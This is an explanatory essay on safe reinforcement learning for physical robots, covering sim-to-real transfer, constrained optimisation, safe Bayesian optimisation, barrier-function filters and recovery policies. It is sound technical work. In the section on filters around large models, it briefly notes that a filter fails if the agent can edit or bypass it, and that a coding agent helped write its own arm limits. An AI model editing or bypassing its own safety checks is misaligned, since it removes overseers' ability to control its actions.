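Skild trained its S1 model to play football by having it compete against recent versions of itself for more than 140 simulated years. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’S S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) reports that S1 first practised dribbling and kicking, with a human example and a separate reward for each drill. It then played matches in which it was rewarded only for goals, and learned to shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall. Skild reports that a physical humanoid running the resulting policy can play against people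 and other robots.

No physical robot could have practised falling on that scale. But Skild has not yet published how it moved the policy from simulation to hardware, and the report gives no figures for falls or collisions in the physical games. Those figures would matter for safety, because a reward for goals alone does not penalize a robot for knocking over a human opponent.

Better evidence comes from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), which reports tests of a wheeled robot driving around obstacles in a laboratory. The share of journeys the robot completed fell from 98.3 percent in simulation to 90.0 percent over 500 physical trials, but its safety rate hardly changed, at 99.1 percent in simulation and 99.2 percent in reality. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, which made the transfer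 easier than it would be in an unfamiliar building.

### Policies that failed on the physical robot

HARBOR provides an unusually direct test because Li and colleagues set up the same four tasks in four simulators and then tried the policies on physical robots. Each simulated score comes from 20,480 trials (five training runs with 4,096 trials each), and each physical score comes from ten trials.

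| Task | IsaacLab: simulated, real | ManiSkill: simulated, real | Genesis: simulated, real | MJLab: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 89%, 5 of 10 | 94%, 6 of 10 | 94%, 6 of 10 | 22%, 1 of 10 |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 94%, 6 of 10 | 65%, 4 of 10 | 78%, 4 of 10 | 12%, 0 of 10 |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100%, 8 of 10 | 100%, 8 of 10 | 94%, 8 of 10 | 100%, 2 of 10 |
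| Grasp an object with a robot hand | 97%, 9 of 10 | 93%, 7 of 10 | 97%, 7 of 10 | 0%, 0 of 10 |

Policies from MJLab succeeded in zero to two of ten real trials, and those from the other three simulators in four to nine. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results inside MJLab mainly to the simulator's physics, because HARBOR struggled to find settings that gave stable control of the robot. This explanation fits three of the four tasks, in which the policies had already done badly in simulation. A rule that only policies that succeed in simulation may move to hardware would have stopped those three.

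The rule would not have stopped the policy for lifting a box. That policy succeeded in every simulated trial but in only two of ten real ones, while policies for the same task from the other simulators succeeded in 24 of 30. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who worked only in MJLab would have seen a perfect score and had no warning of the real failures.

Even the better simulators overestimated real-world performance. Their twelve policies averaged 91 percent in simulation and 65 percent on the robots. The same gap appeared in ENPIRE's block-pushing task.

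Transfer from simulation is even harder for tasks that involve fast contact. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Liu describes an air-hockey arm that scored in 86 percent of simulated attempts but only 12 percent of its first real ones. Its success rate rose to 71 percent after 3,000 attempts on the physical table, which took about 24 hours. Liu concludes that robots should keep learning in the real world, with mathematical limits on their movements like those the arm had throughout.

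### Choosing a policy and approving one

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its estimates of their success rates are wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies for putting away a marker succeeded in 60, 48 and 32 percent of real trials, and in 20, 4 and 0 percent of simulated ones. The order is the same and the correlation is above 0.9, although three policies is a very small sample for calculating a correlation. Because the simulated rates were far too low, a developer who required success in simulation would have rejected some usable policies.

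*H2RBench* (2026) also reports a strong correlation, but it compares two different sets of policies. One set was trained on simulated robot demonstrations and tested in simulation, while the other was trained on real demonstrations and tested on a robot. The result supports simulation as a cheap way to compare training methods, but it does not show that a particular policy will behave the same way on hardware as in simulation. Rankings can also reverse. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), one policy led another 40 percent to 35 percent in reality but trailed it 31 percent to 39 percent in simulation.

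A correlation between success rates in simulation and in the real world can help a team pick the best of five policies, since that only requires ranking them. If a team must keep injuries below one in 10,000 trials, it needs to know the actual injury rate, which the correlation does not provide. The team also needs a simulator that contains the relevant hazards and judges outcomes correctly, which simulators do not always do.

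### Safety limits that held only in simulation

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether policies that respect a safety limit in simulation also respect it on hardware. The researchers trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Each policy had to keep its total cost, a number that counts unsafe behaviour, below a fixed limit. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed below the limit in simulation but "dramatically" broke it on both machines. The tests consisted of five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

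The reason lies partly in how randomization counts harm. If a policy incurs costs C₁ to C_N in N simulated worlds, training usually requires only that their average stay below the limit d:

(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) ÷ N ≤ d

Suppose the limit on average cost is 10, and a robot incurs a cost of 5 on each of nine simulated floors and 50 on a tenth, slippery one. The average is 9.5, so the policy passes. But the robot will work on only one floor, and if that is the slippery one, the cost will be five times the limit. The real floor may also be worse than any in the simulation.

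SPiDR replaces the average with a more pessimistic calculation. At each step, the software asks several simulators with different physics to predict what the robot's action will do. It then adds a penalty to the ordinary cost c:

adjusted cost = c + λv

Here v measures how much the predictions differ, and λ sets how much this disagreement counts. The policy learns to avoid actions whose outcome depends on uncertain physics. With this change, both machines stayed within their limits. The Go1 performed about as well as before, and the car did better because it drove more slowly and no longer overshot its target.

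The weakness of this approach is that the simulators can all be wrong in the same way. If none of the ten simulators models a loose cable, they will make similar predictions about the wrist, and the penalty will be small. The proof by As and colleagues that the real cost stays within the limit holds only if the penalty is large enough to cover the worst difference between the simulators and reality. Engineers cannot measure that difference without data from the real machine, so they have to choose λ themselves. Tangri and Calliess had to tune λ for each environment when they compared SPiDR with their own method.

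The wheeled robot whose safety rate held up had also trained under a pessimistic rule that restricted its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome. With only two studies, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a policy is more likely to remain safe on hardware if its training allows for errors in the simulator.

### How small errors add up

A simulator that is nearly right at every step can still be badly wrong about a whole trial. Gao and colleagues measured this by recording a humanoid's movements in one simulator and replaying the same commands in another. The robot's body was off by an average of 19.5 mm after a quarter of a second and 80.8 mm after a full second. System identification reduced the one-second error only to 77.6 mm.

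A result known as the simulation lemma puts a ceiling on the damage. It uses three numbers:

- e is the simulator's largest error in a single step, measured as total variation. For any event, such as "the jug tips over", the simulated and real probabilities of its happening in the next step differ by at most e.
- c is the most harm that one step can cause.
- g is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later harm count for less. Harm t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ.

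The largest possible total is c + gc + g²c + …, which equals c/(1−g).

Now imagine the real robot and its simulated copy starting together. At each step they part ways with a probability of at most e. Once they have parted, the harm still to come can differ by at most gc/(1−g), as it would if one of them did no further harm and the other did the maximum at every step. Adding this up over all steps, with the discount, gives the largest possible difference between predicted and real harm:

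e × gc/(1−g) × (1 + g + g² + …) = g·e·c/(1−g)²

Take g = 0.99, c = 1 and e = 0.001, so that the simulator is wrong by at most one part in a thousand at each step:

0.99 × 0.001 × 1 ÷ 0.01² = 9.9

The greatest possible harm is 1/(1−0.99) = 100, so an error of 0.1 percent per step can grow to almost 10 percent of that maximum. A policy with a predicted harm of 5, within a limit of 10, could cause as much as 14.9.

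This is a worst case, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the formula slightly overstates it, because it counts the two robots as diverging again after they have already diverged. The paper's exact version gives 9.0 for the same numbers. The difference grows with the error. At e = 0.01, the old formula gives 99 and the exact one gives about 50.

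Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their figure, which proves that the figure cannot be lowered. In terms of harm, the simulated robot in this case stays in a safe state forever, while the real one has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of entering a state where it does the maximum harm from then on. Most robot errors are much milder. For example, a robot whose foot slips usually regains its footing. But the case resembles the accidents that matter most for safe exploration, such as a fire or a crushed hand, because nothing the robot does later can undo them.

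Engineers don't know e in advance, so they have to estimate it by comparing the simulator with real recordings. It can be small for familiar movements and large for new ones. Training can make this problem worse, because it favours movements that score well in simulation, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a simulated robot learns to jump because its motors are stronger than the real ones.

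### Testing in stages

Supporters of simulation can reply that a policy can move from simulation to full operation in stages. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes how this was done for a robot boat that collects floating waste. The policy trained in one simulator and then moved to a second, with different software. In the third stage it steered the real boat, but a program supplied the positions of imaginary waste. If the boat had missed its target then, the researchers would have known to look at the motors, the water or the timing, not the cameras. The boat relied on its own cameras only in the fourth stage.

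Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal that it depends on quirks of the first. Such a test could have exposed the box-lifting policy from MJLab, for example, if that policy had failed in IsaacLab too. But both simulators may omit the same thing, and the later stages still require physical trials.

Those trials also tend to leave out the most dangerous cases. In the excavator study, safety rules restricted the size and weight of the obstacles that the real machine could move. The researchers tested logs and rocks in a second simulator with more accurate soil. The restriction was sensible, but it means that the evidence for harder obstacles comes entirely from simulation.

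### Repairing the simulator with real data

If the simulator is wrong, engineers can correct it from real recordings. Gao and colleagues did so for the Unitree G1 in five steps:

1. They trained policies in simulation to copy human movements from video, such as kicks and jumps.
2. They ran these policies on the physical robot and recorded its motion.
3. They replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, where the robot's motion drifted away from the recording.
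4. They trained a second network to adjust the commands until the simulated robot moved as the real one had. If the real motors were weaker, for example, the network learned to weaken the commands.
5. They trained the policies further in the corrected simulator, then removed the correction and ran them on the physical robot.

The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a balancing movement that was not among the recordings.

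Collecting those recordings broke two of the robots. The fast movements overheated the joint motors, and the team gathered only 100 clips. It needed 400 or more to correct all 23 joints, so it corrected only the four ankle joints. Correcting a simulator requires data from the real trials it was meant to replace. This data is needed most for violent or unfamiliar movements, where the simulator is least accurate and a trial is most likely to do damage.

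### Learning from a policy that is already safe

Tangri and Calliess offer a partial way out with a method called Dejavu, which tests a new policy using only recordings of an old one that is known to be safe. Suppose the old policy pours slowly in 80 percent of trials and at medium speed in 20 percent, while the new one would do the reverse. Slow pours spill 1 ml on average and medium pours spill 5 ml. Dejavu multiplies each recorded spill by the new policy's probability of choosing that speed, divided by the old policy's. Slow pours therefore get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and medium pours get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated average spill under the new policy is:

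0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 × 5 = 4.2 ml

The new policy has not poured anything yet. For a longer task, the software multiplies the weights of successive actions. It then calculates an upper limit on the new policy's average harm, allowing for the chance that the recordings understate it, and approves the policy only if this limit is below the permitted level. Otherwise it collects more recordings of the old policy or rejects the new one. An approved policy becomes the safe one for the next round.

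Each approval carries a small risk of error, and over an unlimited number of tests these risks could add up to certainty. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total risk among the tests. In its simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. Tangri and Calliess cap the probability of ever running an unsafe policy at 10 percent, including the chance that the first policy was unsafe. A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it produces worse candidates, which need more real data to pass or do not pass at all.

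The method has yet to run on hardware. Tangri and Calliess tested it on three tasks in which a second simulator stood in for the real world, and it stayed within its limits in all of them. Two of the tasks allowed up to ten million steps of "real" data, which would take nearly six days of continuous motion at 20 commands a second, the rate at which Li and colleagues ran their robots. The guarantee also assumes that the machine does not change, but real grippers wear out. It covers only average harm, so a serious accident could still occur under an approved policy.

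Dejavu also restricts what a robot can explore. If the old policy has never poured fast, the recordings contain no fast pours to reweight, and the calculation would divide by zero. A new policy can make more use of actions the old one took occasionally, but the recordings cannot show what an entirely new action would do. To find out what a fast pour would do, the engineers would have to trust the simulator or let the arm try it.

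## The view that mathematical limits can make exploration safe

On this view, the arm may try the fast pour on the real machine if a mathematical limit keeps the attempt from doing harm. Engineers define the safe set, and the agent can learn freely inside it.

The best argument for mathematical limits is that nobody has to trust the agent. A rule that caps an arm's speed near a person works equally well whether the agent's policy is good, bad or barely trained. It acts at machine speed and does not need a person to supervise each robot. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a rule against hitting people stays the same whatever the robot is building. They also want safety kept separate from the reward. A designer who subtracts points for danger has to guess how many, because no calculation gives the right number in advance. If the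 penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

Some methods limit the average harm over many trials, while others limit every trial or every instant. The stricter limits require more knowledge before the first trial.

### Limits on average harm

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a trial-and-error task. It lists the states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for harmful steps and a limit d on the total:

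maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns in a trial, and C(π) is its average total cost. For an arm that pours boiling water, the cost might be the number of millilitres that miss the glass, with d = 10.

The most common way to train such a policy is the Lagrangian method, which charges a fine λ for each unit of cost above the limit:

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

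Training software changes the policy to increase this total, measures the cost and adjusts the fine. If the arm spills 12 ml on average, the fine goes up. If it spills 8 ml, the fine goes down, though never below zero. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. Reckless driving can still be profitable if the fine is fixed. The Lagrangian method lets the designer choose an acceptable collision rate, and the software raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

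The penalty increases only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the car collides too often before it learns to collide less. The method therefore limits collisions much better in the finished policy than during exploration.

A limit on the average also permits a single large accident. Suppose the arm fills 99 glasses without spilling anything, then spills a litre over someone's hand on the hundredth. It has spilled an average of 10 ml per trial, which is exactly what the limit allows.

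Designers can avoid this by counting accidents instead of millilitres. If a trial has a cost of 1 when it includes an accident and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of an accident, and d = 0.001 allows an accident in one of every thousand trials. *FISAR* (2020) describes the strictest version, which counts the steps that break a limit and requires the count to be zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a related form, in which the total cost must stay below a threshold with probability 1. These definitions set a better goal, but a learner that starts without knowing which actions cause accidents may have to cause some to find out. It also takes about 3,000 trials without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

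Constrained Policy Optimization was an early attempt to enforce the limit during training as well. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, changed the policy in small steps and accepted a step only if data from the old policy predicted that the new one would stay within d. They proved that the true cost after a step is at most:

d + √(2δ) × g × ε ÷ (1 − g)²

Here δ caps the size of the step, g is the discount used in the simulation lemma, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action can change the expected future cost in any one state. With δ = 0.01 and g = 0.99, the possible excess is about 1,400 × ε. If no step can cost more than 1, the total cost can never exceed 100, so the guarantee gives no useful limit once ε is above about 0.07.

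Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, later tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. They compared it with Lagrangian versions of two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, as percentages of the results for PPO with no limit.

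| Method | Reward | Final policy's excess over the limit | Cost per step across all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian fine | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian fine | 33% | 2% | 27% |

Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded its limit by a wide margin. The Lagrangian methods nearly met theirs but gave up most of the reward, and during training their robots still made about a quarter as much unsafe contact, including collisions, as robots trained without a limit. The limit allowed some of this contact, but on a physical robot all of it would have been real.

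Newer methods offer more protection during learning. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method designed to satisfy the constraints throughout learning with high probability. The resulting policies have run on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, but they were trained in simulation, so these tests do not show that learning on the hardware would have been safe.

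### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets a robot explore only where it is likely to be able to return home. This defines safety without a list of penalties. The paper compares the robot to a beginner flying a model helicopter, who stays low enough to land safely by switching off the motor, and to a skier who avoids a valley that has no lift.

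The software starts with a set of possible maps of the surroundings and a probability for each. An exploration policy is acceptable at safety level p if some single return policy would bring the robot home after a recall at a random time with probability at least p, averaged over the maps.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why simpler definitions fail:

- It is not enough for every map to contain a way home. If the path is on the left in one map and on the right in another, the robot may not know which way to turn.
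- The software cannot merge the maps into one average map. Suppose a door on the way home is either locked or unlocked, with equal probability. On the average map, each push has a 50 percent chance of opening it, so a robot that keeps pushing will get through. A real locked door stays locked.
- A list of safe states and actions can also mislead. An action with a small chance of trapping the robot may be acceptable once, but a robot that repeats it forever will eventually get stuck.

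Deciding whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain, and in one of their examples it doubled the estimated probability of failure. As a result, the robot rejects some safe moves, but the guarantee still holds.

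They tested the method in simulation on a two-by-one-kilometre map of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so many descents were irreversible. They scored each policy by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration scored 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With the method, the score was 7,680 at a safety level of 98 percent, 12,660 at 90 percent and 35,975 at 70 percent. The safety constraint increased learning in this case because a trapped robot collects no more data. But the rover learned most at the 70 percent level, which allows a 30 percent chance of not returning. That may suit a cheap machine but would be unacceptable where people could get hurt.

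With the safety condition, planning each step took between 4.6 and 10.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds without it. That is fast enough for a slow rover on a coarse grid, but not for an arm that needs 20 commands a second.

An agent can also cause harm even if it can return to its starting state. A robot arm can scald someone's hand and then return to its starting position. Ray and colleagues object that the rule is also too strict, because it forbids useful actions that cannot be undone. If the starting state includes the contents of the flask, the rule would forbid most chemistry.

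### Widening the safe range step by step

Safe Bayesian optimization applies safety limits to every trial rather than to the average across trials. It starts with a setting known to be safe and uses each measurement to work out how much further the next trial may go.

Suppose an AI agent in a self-driving laboratory is heating a mixture in a sealed vessel whose pressure must not exceed 8 bar. At 60 °C the pressure is 4 bar. The chemists assume that it rises by at most 0.5 bar per degree. In the worst case, the pressure would reach the limit after another (8 − 4) ÷ 0.5 = 8 degrees, so the agent may try 68 °C. If it measures only 5 bar there, it may go up another (8 − 5) ÷ 0.5 = 6 degrees, to 74 °C.

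Suppose a runaway reaction starts at 70 °C. The reaction gives off heat, the heat speeds up the reaction, and the pressure climbs far faster than 0.5 bar per degree. The vessel may burst at 74 °C even though the agent has followed the rule exactly. The earlier measurements did not reveal this danger, because between 60 and 68 °C the pressure rose by only 0.125 bar per degree, a quarter of the assumed maximum.

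SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this type, also allows for noisy measurements. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for every setting, including settings that nobody has tried. The algorithm takes μ + βσ as the highest plausible pressure, where the multiplier β controls how cautious it is. If L is the maximum rate of change, the agent may move from a safe setting x to a new setting y when:

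highest plausible pressure at x + L × (distance from x to y) ≤ limit

If the sensor in the example could be wrong by 0.5 bar, the agent would have to treat a reading of 4 bar as 4.5 bar and stop at 67 °C.

Within the safe range, SafeOpt considers only settings that might be the best or might extend the range, and picks the one with the most uncertain result. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) notes that the early trials therefore tend to lie at the edge of the range. If the assumed maximum rate is wrong, the agent is also most likely to cause an accident at that edge.

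Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to several limits at once. They proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, the whole sequence of trials stays within every limit. This is much stronger than a limit on the average, but the probability accounts only for noise in the measurements, not for the chance that the assumed rate was wrong. The algorithm also finds only the best setting it can reach through safe ones, so if 90 °C is safe but 80 °C is not, it will never try 90 °C.

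*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) was the first application of the method to a real robot, a drone with four rotors. Berkenkamp and colleagues later used their version to tune a drone's control software for different flying speeds. The method is well suited to tuning a few numbers. If each number has ten possible values, three numbers give 1,000 combinations to check, but ten give ten billion. A neural network has thousands or millions of numbers to tune.

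In practice, users often lose the guarantee without noticing. The value of β that the theory requires depends on the unknown curve's RKHS norm, a measure of roughness that is hard to estimate and has no everyday meaning. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had used a rule of thumb instead, such as β = 2. When they tested that value on an artificial curve, the algorithm broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the correct β, it broke the limit in none. But they knew the curve's roughness because they had made the curve themselves, and a chemist with a new mixture would not have that information.

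The safety of their alternative, LoSBO, depends only on a maximum rate of change and a maximum measurement error, as in the pressure example. A chemist can at least judge whether 0.5 bar per degree is plausible. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking the maximum rate from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. A team that takes it from a simulator still depends on the simulator's accuracy, but for one number instead of a whole policy.

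### Filters that correct each command

A trial can go wrong partway through, so some methods check every command with a safety filter, often called a shield. A shield is meant to keep an arm inside its permitted region, whereas ENPIRE ends the trial once the arm has left.

For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a safety margin h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

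dh/dt ≥ −a × h

The left side is the margin's rate of change, and a is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−at), which never reaches zero. A machine that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there.

Suppose an arm is 0.3 m from a stationary hand, and a = 2 per second. The arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. At 0.1 m it must slow to 0.2 m/s. If the agent commands 1 m/s at 0.3 m, the filter substitutes the closest allowed command, 0.6 m/s. It leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged.

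A larger a lets the arm work faster but requires harder braking. An arm moving at the maximum permitted speed must brake at a² × h, which is 1.2 m/s² in this example. With a = 10, it could approach at 3 m/s and would have to brake at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. If the motors cannot brake that hard, the guarantee fails. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes such filters for laboratory equipment, warns that engineers must match a to what the machine can do.

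The guarantee also depends on the sensors. Suppose the camera overestimates the distance by 5 cm:

| Measured margin | True margin | Speed the filter allows | Speed it should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0 m | 0.10 m/s | 0 m/s |

The arm can touch the hand at 0.1 m/s and keep pushing while the filter calculates that 5 cm remain between them. Engineers can fix this by subtracting the largest possible error from every distance reading, which reduces the working space by 5 cm. But they have to know how large the error can be, and the error has no useful maximum if the camera misses the hand altogether.

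People also move. If the hand approaches at 1 m/s, the arm has to back away at 0.4 m/s to keep the closing speed at 0.6 m/s. If a wall behind the arm prevents this, no command satisfies the rule.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tested such a filter on robots, using it to limit joint positions, speeds, motor torques and collisions. On a physical Unitree H1 humanoid, a policy trained with a safe reinforcement learning method broke these limits 10.04 times a second. The filter reduced this by 92 percent, to 0.80 times a second, and eliminated violations on a Kinova arm. The H1 result counts against relying on safety training alone. But 0.80 violations a second is 48 a minute, and mathematically the method should allow none. Many of these violations may have been harmless, since a joint can briefly exceed its speed limit without hitting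 anyone.

Mathematical limits are harder to apply when a robot must touch things than when it must avoid them. Zhang and colleagues explain that a robot's physics changes abruptly when a gripper touches, sticks to or slides along a surface, so a single smooth safety margin often stops being valid. Distance is also a poor guide to danger during contact, because a command to move slightly into a stiff surface can produce a very large force. Pin insertion and other tasks for which robots most need data involve such contact.

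Another approach gives the learner only actions that keep the machine within its limits. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) compares one such method, ATACOM, to keeping a point on a sphere by moving it only along the surface. The robot's permitted motions all run along a surface defined by its limits. Real controllers act in short steps, so the robot drifts slightly off this surface, and a correction term pulls it back. ATACOM's developers, who tested it on simulated air hockey, concede that small violations remain and that safety at each step does not ensure safety later. They compare the robot to prey that avoids each predator but lets a group surround it.

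### Filters around large robot models

Engineers cannot easily prove anything about the large neural networks that now control many robots. A filter avoids this problem because it checks only the network's output. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters of this kind for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One prevents collisions, and another enforces rules that depend on the meaning of a scene.

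In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) moved the final decision out of the large model. Their system, FEARL, has two parts:

1. A large controller processes the image and the instruction and summarizes them in a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1.
2. A small safety module combines this list with simple sensor readings, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action. It has only two layers of 32 units, which is small enough for existing verification software to analyse.

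Before the robot runs, the software searches for regions of input in which the module always chooses a safe action, whatever the list contains. In those regions, the robot stays safe even if the large model gets the scene completely wrong. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues recorded no violations in any of their simulated environments when they used the shield, and it rarely had to replace an action. The indoor policy also ran on a physical Hello Robot Stretch without further training.

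The proof allows a small error rate, because the software certifies the regions by sampling. It also covers only what the safety sensors can detect. The indoor robot used 11 laser rays over 180 degrees. If the rays are evenly spaced, they are about 30 cm apart at a distance of one metre, so a table leg could stand between two of them undetected.

Some harms can't be detected with a simple sensor. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested a filter for a robot that could spill the contents of a bag. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the safety margin from camera images instead of writing a formula for spilling. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled its contents. A simple filter that switches to a safe action only near the edge of the safe set left the robot little room to move the bag, so the researchers wanted smoother corrections.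 A learned margin extends the method to harms that are hard to describe, but the filter is then only as reliable as the network's estimates, which are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

The proof also offers no protection if the agent can edit the filter or send commands that bypass it. ENPIRE's coding agent, for instance, helped write the limits on its own arms.

### Learning with a recovery policy

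A robot that can reliably recover from a bad movement does not need a formula for every movement. In a recovery method, one policy explores, and a second takes over when the robot is close to danger.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how a team at Google used this method to train a physical four-legged robot. The engineers defined a set of states in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover, for example because its body was too low or tilted too far. When the learner reached such a state, the recovery policy took over. An approximate model of the robot then predicted its next movements, and the learner regained control only if all the predicted states were safe.

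The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, which it had already practised in simulation. During the energy-saving walk, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 percent to nearly zero, so the learner had become safer on its own. During two-legged balance, use of the recovery policy dropped only from about 82.5 to 67.5 percent, so the robot still depended mainly on it.

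This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the learning took place on hardware and Yang counted the falls. But before the count began, the team trained the recovery policy and then adjusted the set of dangerous states by running random movements on the real robot. The theory also ignores errors in the approximate model, and the engineers set some of the switching rules by hand.

The method protects against falls and not much else. When the robot lost its balance on two legs, it caught itself by throwing the other two outward. This recovery works well in an empty laboratory, but it could injure someone standing beside the robot.

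Recovery RL, a related method, learns which situations are dangerous from recordings of earlier safety violations. Someone must first produce those violations in a setting where they do little damage. This may be acceptable when the damage is a broken gripper, but researchers cannot crush people's hands to collect examples.

### Safe learning on physical robots since 2025

Most of the recent robot results in this field, including those on the H1, G1, Crazyflie and Stretch, come from policies that had finished learning elsewhere. These tests show that limits can work on hardware, but a policy that is still learning makes stranger movements and reaches more unfamiliar states.

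A few studies did let machines learn in the physical world. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled a set of models of how the machine might behave and required a policy to satisfy the safety limit in all of them, not just on average. The method also steers exploration by limiting how uncertain the predictions may be. Vignola and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, learning stays safe throughout with high probability, and they report that exploration was safe and efficient in simulation and on robot hardware. The method resembles SPiDR and has the same weakness, which is that all the sampled models can be wrong in the same way.

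The air-hockey arm that kept learning on a physical table is another example. Earlier, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had extended the approach behind ATACOM to collision limits learned from data. They ran the resulting controller on a TIAGo++, a two-armed mobile robot, in tasks that included interaction with people.

These learners adjusted policies for tasks that researchers had defined, and none invented experiments or rewrote its own control software, as a coding agent might. A filter on the motors would work the same way for such an agent, but someone would have to update the limits whenever the agent moved to a new tool, material or task.

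### What engineers must know beforehand

A common objection is that every one of these guarantees assumes the knowledge that exploration is supposed to provide. The requirements differ:

| Method | What it limits | What engineers must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Markov decision process | Average harm per trial | A cost for each kind of harm |
| Return-preserving exploration | The chance of not getting home | Probabilities for the possible surroundings |
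| SafeOpt and LoSBO | Harm in every trial | A safe first setting and a limit on how fast the result can change |
| Control barrier function | Harm at every instant | A safe starting state, a model of the machine's motion and a maximum sensor error |
| Recovery policy | Falls or other named failures | A recovery that works and a reliable sign of danger |

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) argues that, under its own method as well as earlier ones, a learner must draw conclusions about actions it has not tried in order to stay safe throughout training. It can do so only by assuming that those actions resemble ones it has tried.

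A safe starting point is usually the easier requirement to meet. For example, a reactor can start cold, and a robot arm can start by moving slowly. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that engineers can often use a simulation or their experience with the machine to find settings that are safe but perform poorly. One exception is a robot that balances on two legs, because it cannot start by standing still.

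The limit on how fast things change is harder to obtain. Defenders of the method reply that a careful agent can measure it as it explores, starting with small steps. Fiedler and colleagues reject this approach where even one violation is unacceptable, because the measurements require trials that must already be safe.

The pressure example shows how measurement can make exploration more dangerous. Between 60 and 68 °C, the agent measured a rise of 0.125 bar per degree. Suppose it doubles this figure to be cautious and uses 0.25 instead of the chemists' 0.5. It is then allowed a step of (8 − 5) ÷ 0.25 = 12 degrees, to 80 °C, instead of stopping at 74 °C. Steps of one degree would be safer, since the trial would not go far past 70 °C. But even a small step can burst the vessel, because once the reaction heats itself, the pressure no longer depends only on the temperature the agent set.

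Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues offer the most careful version of the reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). Their software generates many random curves that fit the measurements so far, calculates how rough each one is and sets a bound on roughness near the top of the range. As measurements accumulate, the curves become more alike and the bound fits more closely. Tokmak and colleagues proved that the algorithm is safe with high probability and used it on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright.

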